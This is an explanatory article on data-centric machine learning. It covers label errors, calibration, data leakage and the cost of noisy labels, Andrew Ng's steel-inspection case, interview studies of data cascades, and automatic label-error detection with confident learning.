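# Data-centric AI and the need for domain expertise in building reliable prediction models

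## What data-centric AI is and what domain expertise means

Data-centric AI is an approach to machine learning in which developers improve a system by systematically improving its data while keeping the model largely fixed. In model-centric AI, developers instead leave the data as they are and change the model's architecture, training method or settings. The term "data-centric AI" came into wide use in 2021, when the computer scientist Andrew Ng campaigned for the idea, although many of the techniques are decades older. Supporters see particular promise in medicine and manufacturing, where examples are often few and messy. Outsiders also find such data hard to interpret, which raises the question of how much of the work of improving them requires domain expertise, meaning knowledge of the field the data describe rather than of machine learning.

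### How a model learns from examples

A prediction model is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients will be readmitted within 30 days of going home. Its data team gathers the records of past patients. Each record contains features, such as age, earlier admissions and blood test results, and a label, which is the answer the model should learn to predict ("readmitted" or "not readmitted"). The training program starts with arbitrary parameters and compares the model's predictions with the labels. It measures the mismatch as a single number, the loss, and adjusts the parameters slightly to lower it. After many thousands of these steps, the model can estimate a new patient's probability of readmission from their features.

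The program has only the labels and never checks them against what actually happened to the patients, so a wrong label affects its parameters as much as a correct one.

The harm from label errors depends on whether they follow a pattern. Label error is random if, for example, clerical slips flip one label in ten regardless of the patient. Among patients whose true risk of readmission is 20%, 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 80% = 26% will then be labelled "readmitted". Among patients whose true risk is 60%, 58% will be. In general, if slips flip a fraction ε of the labels, a true risk p becomes ε + (1 − 2ε)p. The model's predicted risks move towards 50%, but they are still higher for high-risk patients than for low-risk ones.

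Suppose instead that patients who live near the county border are often readmitted to a neighbouring hospital, and the first hospital records them as "not readmitted". If half of their readmissions are missed, a true risk of 20% looks like 10%, and the model wrongly learns that living near the border lowers the risk. Ten times as many records would only reinforce the mistake. A wrong label that recurs for the same kind of example is called a systematic label error, and the model learns it as if it were correct.

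*Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) describes the same contrast for linear regression, which fits a straight line to the data. The fitted line is right on average if the errors in the recorded outcome are uncorrelated with the features and with the true outcome. Otherwise the line is biased, and more data do not remove the bias. Errors in yes-or-no labels are always correlated with the true outcome, because an error on a "yes" can only turn it into a "no". That is why even the random errors in the hospital example distorted the risks somewhat.

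### Published definitions

Ng describes data-centric AI as the discipline of "systematically engineering the data" that a successful AI system needs, according to MIT Sloan's *Why it's time for 'data-centric artificial intelligence'*. Jakubik, Vössing and colleagues (2022) write in *Data-Centric Artificial Intelligence* that data-centric work generally holds the model fixed and tries to improve performance by refining the existing data or adding new examples, features or labels. They stress that the aim is more appropriate data, which may mean deleting some.

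Other researchers define data-centric AI more broadly. *Data-centric Artificial Intelligence*, a survey by Zha, Bhat and colleagues (2023), defines it as a framework for developing, iterating and maintaining data for AI systems. The first two goals of the framework are to build training data and to build the data that a finished model receives, including test sets that probe particular weaknesses and prompts for language models. The third is to maintain the data, which keep changing in a working system. In *DC-Check*, a checklist for developers, Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar (2022) object to any strict choice between working on the data and working on the model. Their definition also includes using what developers learn about the data to choose and improve the model.

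The narrower definition has one great advantage, which Malerba, Poggi and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric AI Manifesto*, bring out by writing both approaches as optimisation problems. Let D be the training set, V a separate validation set for comparing versions, λ the model's design settings, θ its parameters and L the loss. Ordinary training finds the best parameters for given settings and data:

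θ*(λ, D) = the θ that minimises L(θ, λ; D)

Model-centric work keeps D fixed and looks for better settings:

λ* = the λ that minimises L(θ*(λ, D), λ; V)

Data-centric work keeps λ fixed and looks for a better training set D′:

D* = the D′ in Q(D) that minimises L(θ*(λ, D′), λ; V)

Here Q(D) contains the datasets that score higher than D on a quality index, such as a weighted average of how error-free, relevant, complete and consistent the data are. The team picks weights to suit its field before it changes anything. Only the training set differs between runs, so any fall in the loss on V must come from the change in the data.

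The argument is sound within limits, but it depends heavily on V. If the validation labels contain the same systematic error as the training labels, the dataset that best reproduces the error will score highest. In the hospital example, a training set with the border patients' labels corrected would perform worse on V than the original.

### Is it only old practice renamed?

Advocates of data-centric AI concede that much of it is not new. *What Data‑Centric AI is Not*, a post by Stanford's Hazy Research group, traces training on lower-quality "silver-standard" labels back to at least the 1990s, along with active learning, in which an algorithm picks the examples that people should label next. Data augmentation, which adds altered copies of examples, arguably goes back to Frank Rosenblatt, who built an early neural network in the 1950s. *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (Gopinath,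 Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) notes that data quality researchers have worked since 1996 with Wang and Strong's definition of quality as "fitness for use". *What can Data-Centric AI Learn from Data and ML Engineering?* (Polyzotis and Zaharia, 2021) points out that many organisations already ran applications whose main purpose was to produce high-quality data.

Hazy Research replies that circumstances have changed, because strong models now come ready-made, so inventing a better one is harder than improving the data, and because AI systems stay in service for years and need upkeep. The group had also tried putting domain knowledge into models as constraints, and found that this rarely worked as well as putting the same knowledge into the data. In *The Principles of Data-Centric AI*, Jarrahi, Memariani and Guha (2022) accept that the term covers many earlier practices, but complain that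 AI projects left data work to individual initiative and did it only once, before training.

The objection holds for the techniques, but the reply is strongest on measurement. A database engineer typically checks records against rules, such as whether a date is valid. Jakubik and colleagues propose to judge a change in the data by retraining the same model and checking whether it predicts better. Statisticians will recognise this as an ordinary controlled experiment, and it is a stricter test than checking that records follow the rules.

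### The working loop

Work proceeds in rounds. Before the first round, the team sets aside a validation set and a held-out test set. It uses the test set only at the end, to estimate how the model will do on new cases. MIT CSAIL's *Data-Centric AI vs. Model-Centric AI*, the opening lecture of a university course, recommends exploring the data and fixing the gross problems, training a baseline model, using that model to help improve the data, and only then trying other kinds of model. The lecturers warn students against the temptation to skip the third step.

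Jarrahi and colleagues divide each round into error analysis, a change to the data and a new assessment of data quality. During error analysis, the team checks whether the data cover the real problem well enough and whether the labellers all followed the same procedure. The hospital's team might notice that its model performs oddly on patients from a few postcodes. Someone who knows the district tells the team about the neighbouring hospital. The team then obtains that hospital's admission records, corrects the labels, retrains the same model and compares the two versions on the validation set.

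The team needs a separate test set because each such comparison makes the validation set a less reliable measure of performance. After fifty rounds, the team has kept fifty changes that happened to suit those particular patients, some of them by luck. The test set must stay untouched by tuning, but its labels may need correcting too. Once the border patients' training labels are right, the model will give them a risk of 20%. Uncorrected test labels will show 10%, so the better model will appear to overestimate risk twofold. The team therefore has to correct the test labels by the same rule, without looking at the model's predictions for those patients.

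### Reliability is more than average accuracy

Suppose the hospital tests its model on 1,000 new patients, of whom 40 are on dialysis. The numbers are again invented.

| Group | Patients | Correct predictions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not on dialysis | 960 | 942 | 98% |
| On dialysis | 40 | 8 | 20% |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

The 95% average is correct, but it gives almost no information about the dialysis patients, who make up 4% of all patients and account for 32 of the 50 errors. Accuracy can mislead even without such groups. If only 5% of all patients return within 30 days, a program that always predicts "not readmitted" is also right 95% of the time, but it identifies none of the patients who return.

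The table was easy to draw up because somebody had recorded who was on dialysis, but often nobody has recorded this kind of information. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) describes how a broad label can cover several distinct conditions, and reports performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets. Simple clustering algorithms helped find some of these subsets. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) likewise describes how clinically important failures do not always match the categories that developers have recorded.

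For models that give probabilities, researchers usually report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Because the AUROC depends only on the ranking, halving every predicted risk would not change it. Calibration, which the AUROC does not measure, is how closely the predicted risks match the observed rates. If a model is well calibrated, about 10 in 100 patients to whom it gives a 10% risk go on to have the event.

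*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk. In two million patients, the models ranked people almost equally well, with an AUROC of 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham, but NICE Framingham overestimated risk. At the usual treatment threshold of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and NICE Framingham would select 206. A hospital that chose by AUROC alone would therefore have picked NICE Framingham and selected nearly twice as many men for treatment.

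A model that performs well in one place may not perform well in another. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for coronary artery disease built from data on 5,677 patients at 18 European and American centres. On 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, it overestimated risk and its predictions were too extreme, even though the disease was more common there (44% of patients against 31%). Predictions can also become less accurate over time. European fertility clinics have moved towards transferring fewer embryos and freezing more, which can make a model trained on older treatment cycles less accurate.

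Seedat and colleagues separate such changes into three kinds. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same. In label shift, the outcome becomes more or less frequent. In concept drift, the relation itself changes. For example, if the hospital began sending nurses to visit patients at home, a patient with the same inputs might have a lower risk than before. Concept drift calls for retraining on recent data, while extra examples of the newly common inputs may be enough for covariate shift. Their checklist has 13 questions about data, training, testing and deployment for developers to answer before they build the system.

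So reliability here means good predictions on average, calibrated risks, and performance that holds up across subgroups, at new sites and at later dates.

### What can go wrong with data

Wrong labels are the most obvious fault in a dataset. Some are slips, and others reflect honest disagreement. MIT Sloan reports Ng's example of a factory where well-trained inspectors differ on whether a pill is "chipped" or "scratched". Jarrahi and colleagues recommend measuring agreement between labellers with statistics such as kappa, which discounts the matches expected by chance. High agreement does not prove that the labels are correct, because labellers can share a mistake. Algorithms can also search for suspicious labels.

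An accurate label can still be the wrong thing to predict. A proxy label is a recorded quantity that developers use in place of the one that matters, such as health spending in place of health need. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) observes that people making a decision reason about the broader matter (whether a patient has a disease, how well an applicant would do the job), while a model is trained to predict whatever an existing dataset happens to contain. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) distinguishes two reasons for this gap. The first is that some outcomes cannot be observed. Nobody can observe true criminal behaviour, so courts' risk tools predict re-arrest, which also depends on where the police patrol. Developers can at best check whether their conclusions hold under different assumptions about how arrests relate to offences. The second is that some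 outcomes take too much time and money to measure. Staff could assess health need in detail if they had the resources, so the remedy there is to collect a better label.

Software can handle some of the work of dealing with missing and impossible values. A program can flag a body temperature of 370 degrees and even suggest that a decimal point is missing. Blanks are harder to interpret. A missing blood test may mean that the sample was lost, or that the doctor saw a healthy patient and ordered no test. In the second case, the blank is itself a sign of health, and filling it with the average of other patients' results would erase that information.

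Leakage means that the training or test data contain information that would not be available when a real prediction is made, which makes a model look better in testing than it will be in use. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) sorts leakage into eight types. Several are failures to keep training and test data apart, for example when the same record appears in both, or when researchers fill in missing values using the whole dataset before splitting it. General checks can catch much of this. Another type is the use of a feature that the model should not have, and recognizing it requires knowing what the feature means. For example, one study predicted high blood pressure from data that included whether the patient was taking drugs for it. Statistical tests cannot identify that feature as illegitimate, because they show only that it predicts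 very well. Kapoor and Narayanan do not subdivide this type, because judging whether a feature is legitimate "requires domain knowledge" and varies from problem to problem.

By May 2024, the running list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* page covered 648 papers affected by leakage, in 30 fields. In civil war prediction, Kapoor and Narayanan reran the analyses from every paper in their review that claimed a large advantage for complex models over logistic regression, a decades-old method. Once they removed the leakage, the complex models did not perform substantively better.

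The last fault is having too few examples of some group, which makes the model perform badly for that group. This problem is known as representation bias. Seedat and colleagues describe how, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, researchers trained models to tell the chest scans of Covid patients from those of a control group. The controls came from a popular public dataset, and many researchers did not realise that the patients in it were children. Because the data included no healthy adults, the models learned to tell adults from children instead of detecting Covid. Generating artificial examples is only a partial solution. One practitioner told Gopinath and colleagues that when a team has only a few real samples, the synthetic ones cluster around them and leave the boundary between the classes as thinly covered as before.

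### What an expert can add

An expert can contribute to a dataset by giving the correct answer for an individual case. Ng suggests that engineers who want a model to recognise parts of cells should have cell biologists label the images. This is expensive because every example adds to the cost. Jakubik and colleagues therefore want software to pick out the images that are probably mislabelled, so that a physician has to review only those.

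An expert may instead supply the rule that defines correct answers, such as how long a mark on a pill must be before it counts as a scratch, or whether a planned return for chemotherapy counts as a readmission. A group of experts has to agree on such a rule only once. After that, careful people without their training may be able to apply it, and perhaps a language model can too.

Another kind of domain expertise is knowing how the data came to be recorded. Examples include knowing that patients who live near a border go elsewhere for care, that doctors order a certain test only when they are worried, or that the scans in a public dataset show children. One such fact can lead a team to change thousands of labels or remove a feature. The person who knows it may be a ward nurse or a billing clerk rather than a senior specialist.

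Sources disagree about how far gains from better data depend on thorough domain knowledge. Jakubik and colleagues nearly build this dependence into the definition of data-centric AI, which in their view requires people in the loop to guarantee access to such knowledge. MIT CSAIL's course takes nearly the opposite approach, teaching algorithms that use a trained model's outputs to find mislabelled examples in any field. Zha and colleagues take a middle position, expecting automation to do well at tasks such as data augmentation but considering people essential for tasks such as labelling, where the aim is to align data with human intentions.

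A random label error can usually be detected from the dataset itself, because the label clashes with those of similar examples. A systematic error is harder to detect this way because similar examples are mislabelled too. An engineer on driving systems told Gopinath and colleagues about using a trained model to find bad annotations by looking for sequences where its loss was unusually high. This worked at a scale human reviewers could not match, but the interviewers note that the model had learned from annotations of the same kind and shared their blind spots. Finding the errors it misses requires information from outside the dataset. An expert can provide this, but so might a second hospital's records or a language model trained on a large amount of medical text.

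The claim that data-centric AI needs domain expertise is false if taken literally, because deleting duplicate records, for example, doesn't require a physician. The need for expertise is better tested separately for each kind of data fault. Evidence supports it when experts find or repair a fault that software and laypeople miss, and the retrained model then performs better against trustworthy labels. If a general method produces the same improvement, that counts against it.

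Some recent evidence favours domain experts. *AgentDS Technical Report* (2026) describes a set of data science challenges from particular fields and how participants used AI agents, which are language models that carry out a task in several steps with tools such as code. Some participants improved their models with rules from the field, such as credit risk thresholds, that standard methods had not found. One team attempted seventeen challenges and concluded that features designed with domain knowledge consistently beat blind automation. However, these are the participants' own explanations, and it is hard to tell from them how much of the improvement came from domain knowledge rather than general skill in data science.

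## A steel plant's defect detector and the case for fixing the data

When Andrew Ng began his campaign for data-centric AI in March 2021, he illustrated it with a steel plant. The plant used a model to look for 39 kinds of defect in photographs of steel sheets, but it made too many mistakes. Several teams tried and failed to improve its results by changing the model. An engineer from Landing AI, a company Ng founded, then succeeded by cleaning up the labels. Landing AI sells LandingLens, a program for building such inspection systems.

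Ng set out the reasoning in an open letter, *Data-Centric AI Development, Part 2*, on the day of his first talk on the subject. Many teams instinctively turn to the code when a system underperforms. Ng argued that teams with fewer than about 10,000 examples would often get further by checking the data. They should ask whether the labels are unambiguous, whether the examples cover the important cases, and whether the team finds out quickly enough when conditions change.

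### The figures

In an October 2021 talk, *The Data-Centric AI Approach With Andrew Ng*, Ng recounted that the plant had reached 76% accuracy and wanted 90%. Teams working on the model tried different settings and network architectures for months without improving it. Landing AI's engineer took about two weeks to get above 90%.

Write-ups of Ng's presentation give more exact figures. Dovidavicius (2022), in *Data-Centric AI*, gives a baseline of 76.2%, which work on the model did not improve and work on the data raised by 16.9 points, to 93.1%. 1Cademy's April 2021 note, *Comparison of Improvements to Code and to Data*, gives the same two gains, and Moreno (2022), in *Perks of Having Data-Centric AI in the Corporate World*, gives the same baseline. If these figures are right, the new labels removed 71% of the errors.

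Landing AI's own case study, *LandingLens Deep-Learning Software Cracks Complex Steel Inspection Code*, gives only a range for the old model, 70% to 80%, which was worse than the plant's human inspectors. It puts the new model at 93%. These figures are consistent with Ng's, although the two accounts may not measure quite the same thing. The case study's 93% refers to detecting "critical defects", while Ng spoke of accuracy without saying how the plant calculated it.

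### One defect, two ways to mark it

Ng describes one of the faults in detail in his talk. Specks of lubricant on the steel count as a "foreign particle" defect, and about 30 of the roughly 10,000 images showed it. Two of the people labelling the images drew rectangles around these defects in different ways, both of which Ng thought reasonable. The other teams had worked on the project for months without noticing. Someone from Landing AI spotted the difference with the company's software and asked the second person to follow the first person's method, which fixed the inconsistency in two days.

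Such differences do harm because the model learns from the image alone, with no record of who labelled it. Suppose one inspector rejects every scratch longer than 2 mm and another rejects only those longer than 3 mm. The label on a 2.5 mm scratch then depends on who was on shift, so the model cannot reliably predict it from the image. Ng's remedy is to sort the images by scratch length, choose one threshold and relabel everything to match.

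He supports this with a result from learning theory. If a clear rule connects images to labels, the model's error on new images can shrink in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of training examples. If the labels are noisy, it may shrink only in proportion to 1/√m, so cutting the error to a tenth takes 100 times as many examples instead of 10. A factory may have only 50 pictures of a defect, too few to average out the noise the way a consumer internet company can with a hundred million.

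Landing AI's *From Big Data to Good Data* (2022), a white paper, puts numbers on the cost. With 10% of labels wrong, a manufacturer needs 1.88 times as much data to reach a given accuracy, and with 30% wrong it needs 8.4 times as much. The paper credits these figures to "AI theory" without deriving them, but they match a standard formula from information theory for yes-or-no labels that flip at random with probability ε:

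data needed = 1 / (1 − H(ε)), where H(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

H(ε) is the share of each label's information that the errors destroy. For ε = 0.1 it is 0.469, which leaves 0.531, and 1 / 0.531 = 1.88. The formula covers random label errors but not systematic ones, which extra images cannot fix.

To find inconsistencies, Ng has two people label the same sample of images independently. Each disagreement points to a gap in the instructions, so the labellers decide together how to treat such images and record the decision in what manufacturers call a defect book. His slides, *The Data-centric AI Approach*, recommend illustrating the book with typical examples of each defect, borderline cases, near misses and anything else that has caused confusion. *How Data-Centric AI Bolsters Deep Learning for the Small-Data Masses*, a conference report that Landing AI republished, describes a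 defect book for pills that shows whether to draw one rectangle or two around two chips. The team then relabels the images, retrains the model, looks for the kind of defect on which it still does worst and repeats the process for that defect.

### Who supplied the knowledge of steel

Factories usually give the labelling to the few production leads and quality engineers who can tell the defects apart. Landing AI says this causes many bad labels, because these people must label thousands of images by the project's deadline and become less accurate as they tire. In the steel project, the plant's experts and Landing AI's engineers agreed on definitions and put them in the defect book. Temporary workers hired locally then classified the defects and drew the rectangles, while the experts reviewed, revised and approved the results.

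The project still depended on experts, but they spent less of their time on individual images and more on rules and checking. Ng has described labels as how a manufacturer "expresses the domain knowledge" of what a good sheet of steel is, and Landing AI presents its software as a tool for manufacturing experts rather than programmers.

The steps did not all need the same knowledge, however. An engineer found the inconsistent rectangles by comparing them, which requires no knowledge of steel, and the plant's own staff had apparently missed them. Repairing them took little more. On matters such as the size of a rectangle, Ng says that "almost any standard is better than no standard", much as it hardly matters which side of the road a country drives on. A threshold for scratches is different. Whether a 2.5 mm scratch spoils a sheet depends on what the buyer will do with the steel, and a threshold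 picked for convenience would turn an inconsistency into a systematic label error. (Doctors who disagree over a scan have the same problem in a graver form, since the patient either has the disease or does not.)

### How far one project can be trusted

The evidence comes from the firm that sells the tool, and outsiders can't check it. The published accounts include no test set, no results for each kind of defect and no record of the hours spent on either approach.

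The foreign-particle example accounts for only a small part of the gain. Thirty images are 0.3% of the dataset. Even if the plant averaged its accuracy over the 39 kinds of defect, perfect results on one kind could add at most 2.6 points directly. Most of the 16.9 points must have come from other repairs, which Ng did not describe.

It is also unclear whether the project relabelled the test images. Suppose two people each labelled half of a test set, and would disagree on 20% of the images. A model that always agreed with the first person would score 90%, because it would match every label in one half and 80% of those in the other. Relabelling the second half by the first person's rules would raise the same model's score to 100%. Correcting the test labels would have been proper, but part of the improvement would then have come from the change in labels rather than from a better model. Inconsistent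 test labels would also help to explain why months of work on the model produced no improvement.

The model also changed. According to the case study, the team built "a new deep-learning model" and spent some of its time, though less than 10%, on model iterations. Ng compares a few teams working for several months with one engineer working for two weeks, but he leaves out the temporary workers and the plant's experts. The data work also came after others had already tuned the model, when there was perhaps little left to gain from more tuning.

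Ng mentions a solar-panel project and another surface inspection project in which work on the data also helped more than work on the model. But he chose these examples himself, and a company has no reason to advertise projects in which relabelling failed. The steel project makes it credible that inconsistent labels can hold back a model regardless of its architecture, though it cannot show how common this is.

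### Data failures in high-stakes fields

Better evidence on how often data problems occur appeared within weeks of Ng's first talk. For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (2021), Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues at Google interviewed 53 people who built AI systems for fields where mistakes can hurt someone. Nineteen worked in health, ten in food and agriculture, and the rest in areas such as credit, the environment and public safety. Twenty-three were based in India or worked mainly on projects there, 16 in the United States and 14 in East and West African countries. The interviews, held between May and July 2020, lasted about 75 minutes each.

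The researchers were looking for what they call data cascades, in which a problem with the data sets off further problems later in a project. Of the 53 practitioners, 92% had experienced at least one and 45.3% had experienced two or more in a given project. The team traced the cascades to four causes:

| Cause | All | India | East and West Africa | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messy or changing physical conditions | 54.7% | 56.5% | 42.9% | 62.5% |
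| Inadequate domain expertise | 43.4% | 47.8% | 57.1% | 25.0% |
| Conflicting rewards | 32.1% | 30.4% | 57.1% | 12.5% |
| Poor documentation | 20.8% | 17.4% | 35.7% | 12.5% |

Weak domain expertise came second, with 23 people reporting it. Developers had discarded records, corrected values or merged datasets in fields they did not know well. Many teams did work with experts, but mostly to collect data or to find out why a finished model was failing.

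A conservation team in India, for example, built a model to predict where poachers would strike. Once it was in use, patrollers disputed the predicted locations, and the developers learned from them that most poaching attacks were missing from the data. Following the predictions could have concentrated scarce patrols in some areas and driven poaching into others. Ng's method would not have revealed the missing attacks, because two people can compare labels only for recorded attacks, and a held-out test set from the same records would have had the same gap. The patrollers' knowledge was indispensable here, unlike the steel experts' knowledge in drawing rectangles.

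In other cases, nobody could fix the labels even after finding the fault. A practitioner who worked with insurance data in India estimated that 10% to 15% of past claim decisions were wrong, and saw no way to correct them. Two assessors might reasonably have decided the same claim differently.

The most common cause on the list had more to do with equipment and surroundings. Wind and rain moved traffic cameras until the models that relied on them stopped detecting violations. Developers had trained eye disease models on clean images, and specks of dust made the models fail in use. Such failures went unnoticed for up to two or three years. An experienced camera technician or clinic nurse might have predicted some of them, so the categories probably overlap.

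These percentages describe what people reported about their own projects, and the researchers found participants partly through personal contacts and referrals, so the figures do not show how common cascades are in AI generally. The regional groups are small, and the 25% for the United States is four people. American teams also mostly adapted existing data, whereas most teams in India and Africa collected theirs from scratch, which gave them more decisions to get wrong. Above all, the study did not compare teams that involved experts throughout with teams that did not. Sambasivan (2021), in *Data Cascades in Machine Learning*, writes only that reliance on technical over domain expertise "appeared to set off" the cascades. The interviews are good evidence that a lack of domain knowledge often does damage, but they do not measure how much having it improves a model's accuracy.

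### The campaign since 2021

Ng's term caught on quickly. By October 2021, several companies that sold data tools had put it on their homepages, and that December Ng helped run a workshop on the subject at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Ng announced in *How To Unlock AI Value* that Landing AI had raised $57 million to continue building its data-centric platform. *DataPerf* (2022), whose many contributors include Ng, presented a set of benchmarks for work on data. In *Machine Learning Q and AI*, Raschka suggests that the new name made caring about data quality attractive again, after many people had found the job tedious or thankless.

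In September 2026 the company was still selling LandingLens as data-centric AI. On its page *Data-Centric AI*, it promises that customers can build computer vision applications ten times faster, again without publishing a comparison.

Engineers now rely more on models to check data, but the practitioners whom Gopinath and colleagues interviewed between April and June 2026 still inspected some data by hand because automatic checks miss certain errors. One example is a misplaced lane marking in lidar data, the three-dimensional maps that self-driving cars make with laser pulses. An engineer explained that no script could catch this error and that there were too many markings for anyone to check them all. Different teams were responsible for data sources, models and checks, but nobody was responsible for the whole process, so a defect could pass through several stages that each seemed correct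 before anyone noticed it.

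## Finding wrong labels automatically

Ng finds inconsistent labels by having two people label the same images, but most datasets have only one label per example. Software can still search such a dataset for wrong labels by training a model on it and looking for examples where the label and the prediction differ. A popular way to do this is confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang worked out in detail in *Confident Learning* (2019) and released as a free program called cleanlab. Cleanlab needs only the labels and a model's predicted probabilities, so it can check the labels on X-rays, product reviews or scanned letters.

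### How confident learning works

The program begins with cross-validation. A model can memorise the labels in its training data, so its predictions for those examples would reveal little about whether the labels are correct. The program divides the dataset into, say, four parts, trains a model on three and predicts the labels in the fourth. It repeats this until every example has a prediction from a model that was not trained on it.

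Next, the program sets a threshold for each class. Let p(j; x) be the predicted probability that example x belongs to class j. Then

t(j) = the average of p(j; x) over all examples labelled j

If the model is overconfident about one class, the threshold for that class rises accordingly. The program then counts how often each label seems to stand in for another:

C(i, j) = the number of examples labelled i with p(j; x) ≥ t(j)

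An example that passes several thresholds counts only for its most probable class, and one that passes none does not count. If the class an example counts for differs from its given label, the label is probably wrong.

Suppose a clinic has ten photographs labelled "eczema" or "psoriasis", and cross-validation gives these invented probabilities:

| Photo | Label | Eczema | Psoriasis | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
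| 1 | Eczema | 0.90 | 0.10 | Eczema |
| 2 | Eczema | 0.80 | 0.20 | Eczema |
| 3 | Eczema | 0.75 | 0.25 | Eczema |
| 4 | Eczema | 0.70 | 0.30 | Eczema |
| 5 | Eczema | 0.05 | 0.95 | **Psoriasis** |
| 6 | Psoriasis | 0.02 | 0.98 | Psoriasis |
| 7 | Psoriasis | 0.05 | 0.95 | Psoriasis |
| 8 | Psoriasis | 0.08 | 0.92 | Psoriasis |
| 9 | Psoriasis | 0.55 | 0.45 | Neither |
| 10 | Psoriasis | 0.80 | 0.20 | **Eczema** |

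The eczema threshold is the mean eczema probability of the first five photographs, (0.90 + 0.80 + 0.75 + 0.70 + 0.05) / 5 = 0.64. The psoriasis threshold, calculated the same way from the last five, is 0.70. The program flags photos 5 and 10 because each passes the threshold for the class it isn't labeled with. A simpler rule that flagged every photo whose label differs from its most probable class would also flag photo 9, where eczema is slightly more probable than psoriasis. The program doesn't flag it because its eczema probability, 0.55, is below the threshold.

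To estimate the error rate, the program scales the counts up to the full number of labels. One in five of the counted eczema labels looks wrong, as does one in four of the counted psoriasis labels. The program therefore estimates 1 error among the five eczema labels and 1.25 among the five psoriasis labels, which is 2.25 errors in ten labels, or 22.5%.

The program can then rank the examples by margin, lowest first. The margin is the probability of the given label minus that of the most likely alternative. Photo 5 is first at −0.90, then photo 10 at −0.60 and photo 9 at −0.10. The team can have someone review the top of the list, or delete the two worst examples and retrain the model, giving the remaining examples extra weight to make up for the deleted ones.

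Northcutt and colleagues tested a program that finds wrong labels. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and changed 20% of the training labels at random. The program found 86% of the wrong labels, and 67% of the labels it flagged were actually wrong. Removing the flagged images raised the model's accuracy on clean test data from 78.4% to 91.1%. With 70% of the labels wrong, accuracy rose only from 27.0% to 32.4%.

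The counts can also reveal badly defined classes. In ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the largest count was 645 images labelled "projectile" that looked like missiles, and 433 images labelled "missile" looked like projectiles. The swimsuit class "maillot" appeared twice. Software can find such pairs, but a person has to decide whether a missile should count as a projectile.

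### Errors in ten well-known test sets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used confident learning to flag likely label errors in ten datasets that researchers routinely use to compare models. They showed each flagged example (or a sample, for the two largest datasets) to five paid crowd workers, and counted a label as wrong if fewer than three accepted it. On average, the workers confirmed 51% of the flags. The paper estimated an average error rate of at least 3.3%, ranging from 0.15% for handwritten digits to 10.1% for doodles.

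These are minimum figures, because the workers checked only what the software had flagged. For ImageNet, more careful reviewers also examined 1,000 unflagged images, one from each class. They found a problem with 16% of the labels, compared with 41% among flagged images. Most of the problems in the unflagged group were images that also showed something else, rather than plain mistakes. But 89% of ImageNet's images were unflagged, so confident learning had found only about a quarter of the problems.

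The reviewers were not specialists, but they looked up unfamiliar classes online and spent 67 seconds on each label, compared with the crowd workers' 5 seconds. Both groups rejected about the same share of labels on the same flagged images, which suggests that laypeople can check everyday categories well if the software shows them sample pictures. In one case, however, the workers changed a label from "tick" to "scorpion", as the software suggested, when the animal was a camel spider.

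Correcting the labels left the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet models largely unchanged, but it nearly reversed the ranking on the 1,428 images that had received a new label. NASNet-large, the best model by the original labels, fell to 29th, while the small ResNet-18 rose from last place to first. ResNet-18 predicted the corrected label for 82% of these images, compared with 66% for NASNet-large. NASNet-large predicted the original wrong label for 20% of them, compared with 7% for ResNet-18.

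Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger models also learn the labellers' habitual mistakes. They calculate that ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 if mislabelled images made up 9% of the test set instead of 2.9%. This reversal may partly reflect how the images were selected, though. The audit used a ResNet-50 both to find the errors and to suggest the corrections, which favours models that make similar predictions.

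### Why systematic errors escape

Northcutt and colleagues assume that the chance of a wrong label depends only on an example's true class. Under this assumption, confident learning can find the wrong labels in a class even when they outnumber the correct ones. Suppose the clinic has equal numbers of the two diseases, and its staff write "eczema" on 95% of the eczema photographs and on 60% of the psoriasis photographs. If the mistakes are otherwise random, an ideal model gives every psoriasis photograph a 40% probability of the label "psoriasis" and a 60% probability of "eczema". The thresholds are 36% for psoriasis and 81% for eczema. Each psoriasis photograph therefore meets only the psoriasis threshold, and the program flags every psoriasis photograph labeled "eczema".

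The program can miss mistakes that follow a visible pattern. Suppose the staff recognise most psoriasis but always mistake guttate psoriasis, a form with small drop-shaped spots, for eczema. Every photograph of such spots in the training data is then labelled "eczema", so the model might give the next one a 95% probability of eczema. This is well above the threshold, so the program counts the label as correct. If one doctor labels a guttate case correctly, the program will flag that label as an error, and deleting it removes the only evidence of the staff's mistake from the dataset.

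If the staff labeled all psoriasis "eczema", the dataset would have no psoriasis class for the program to compare with. Only outside information, such as biopsy results, could then reveal the mistake.

An audit suggests that models also learn wrong labels on a large scale. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) reviewed the labels of 400,000 scanned pages that became public through lawsuits against American tobacco companies. Researchers use these pages to test how well models sort documents into 16 categories, but nobody had published definitions, so Larson and Leach first had to write some. By these definitions, about 10.5% of the labels were wrong, ranging from 1.5% of "resume" labels to 31.3% of "letter" labels.

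The leading published model nevertheless matches 98.8% of the original test labels. If about 10.5% of these are wrong too, the model must reproduce roughly nine in ten of the wrong ones, because its predictions differ from only 1.2% of all the labels. A program that flags labels that differ from such a model's predictions would therefore miss most of the errors. Some of the agreement may come from memorised labels rather than learned patterns, because 35.2% of the test pages have a near-duplicate in the training set.

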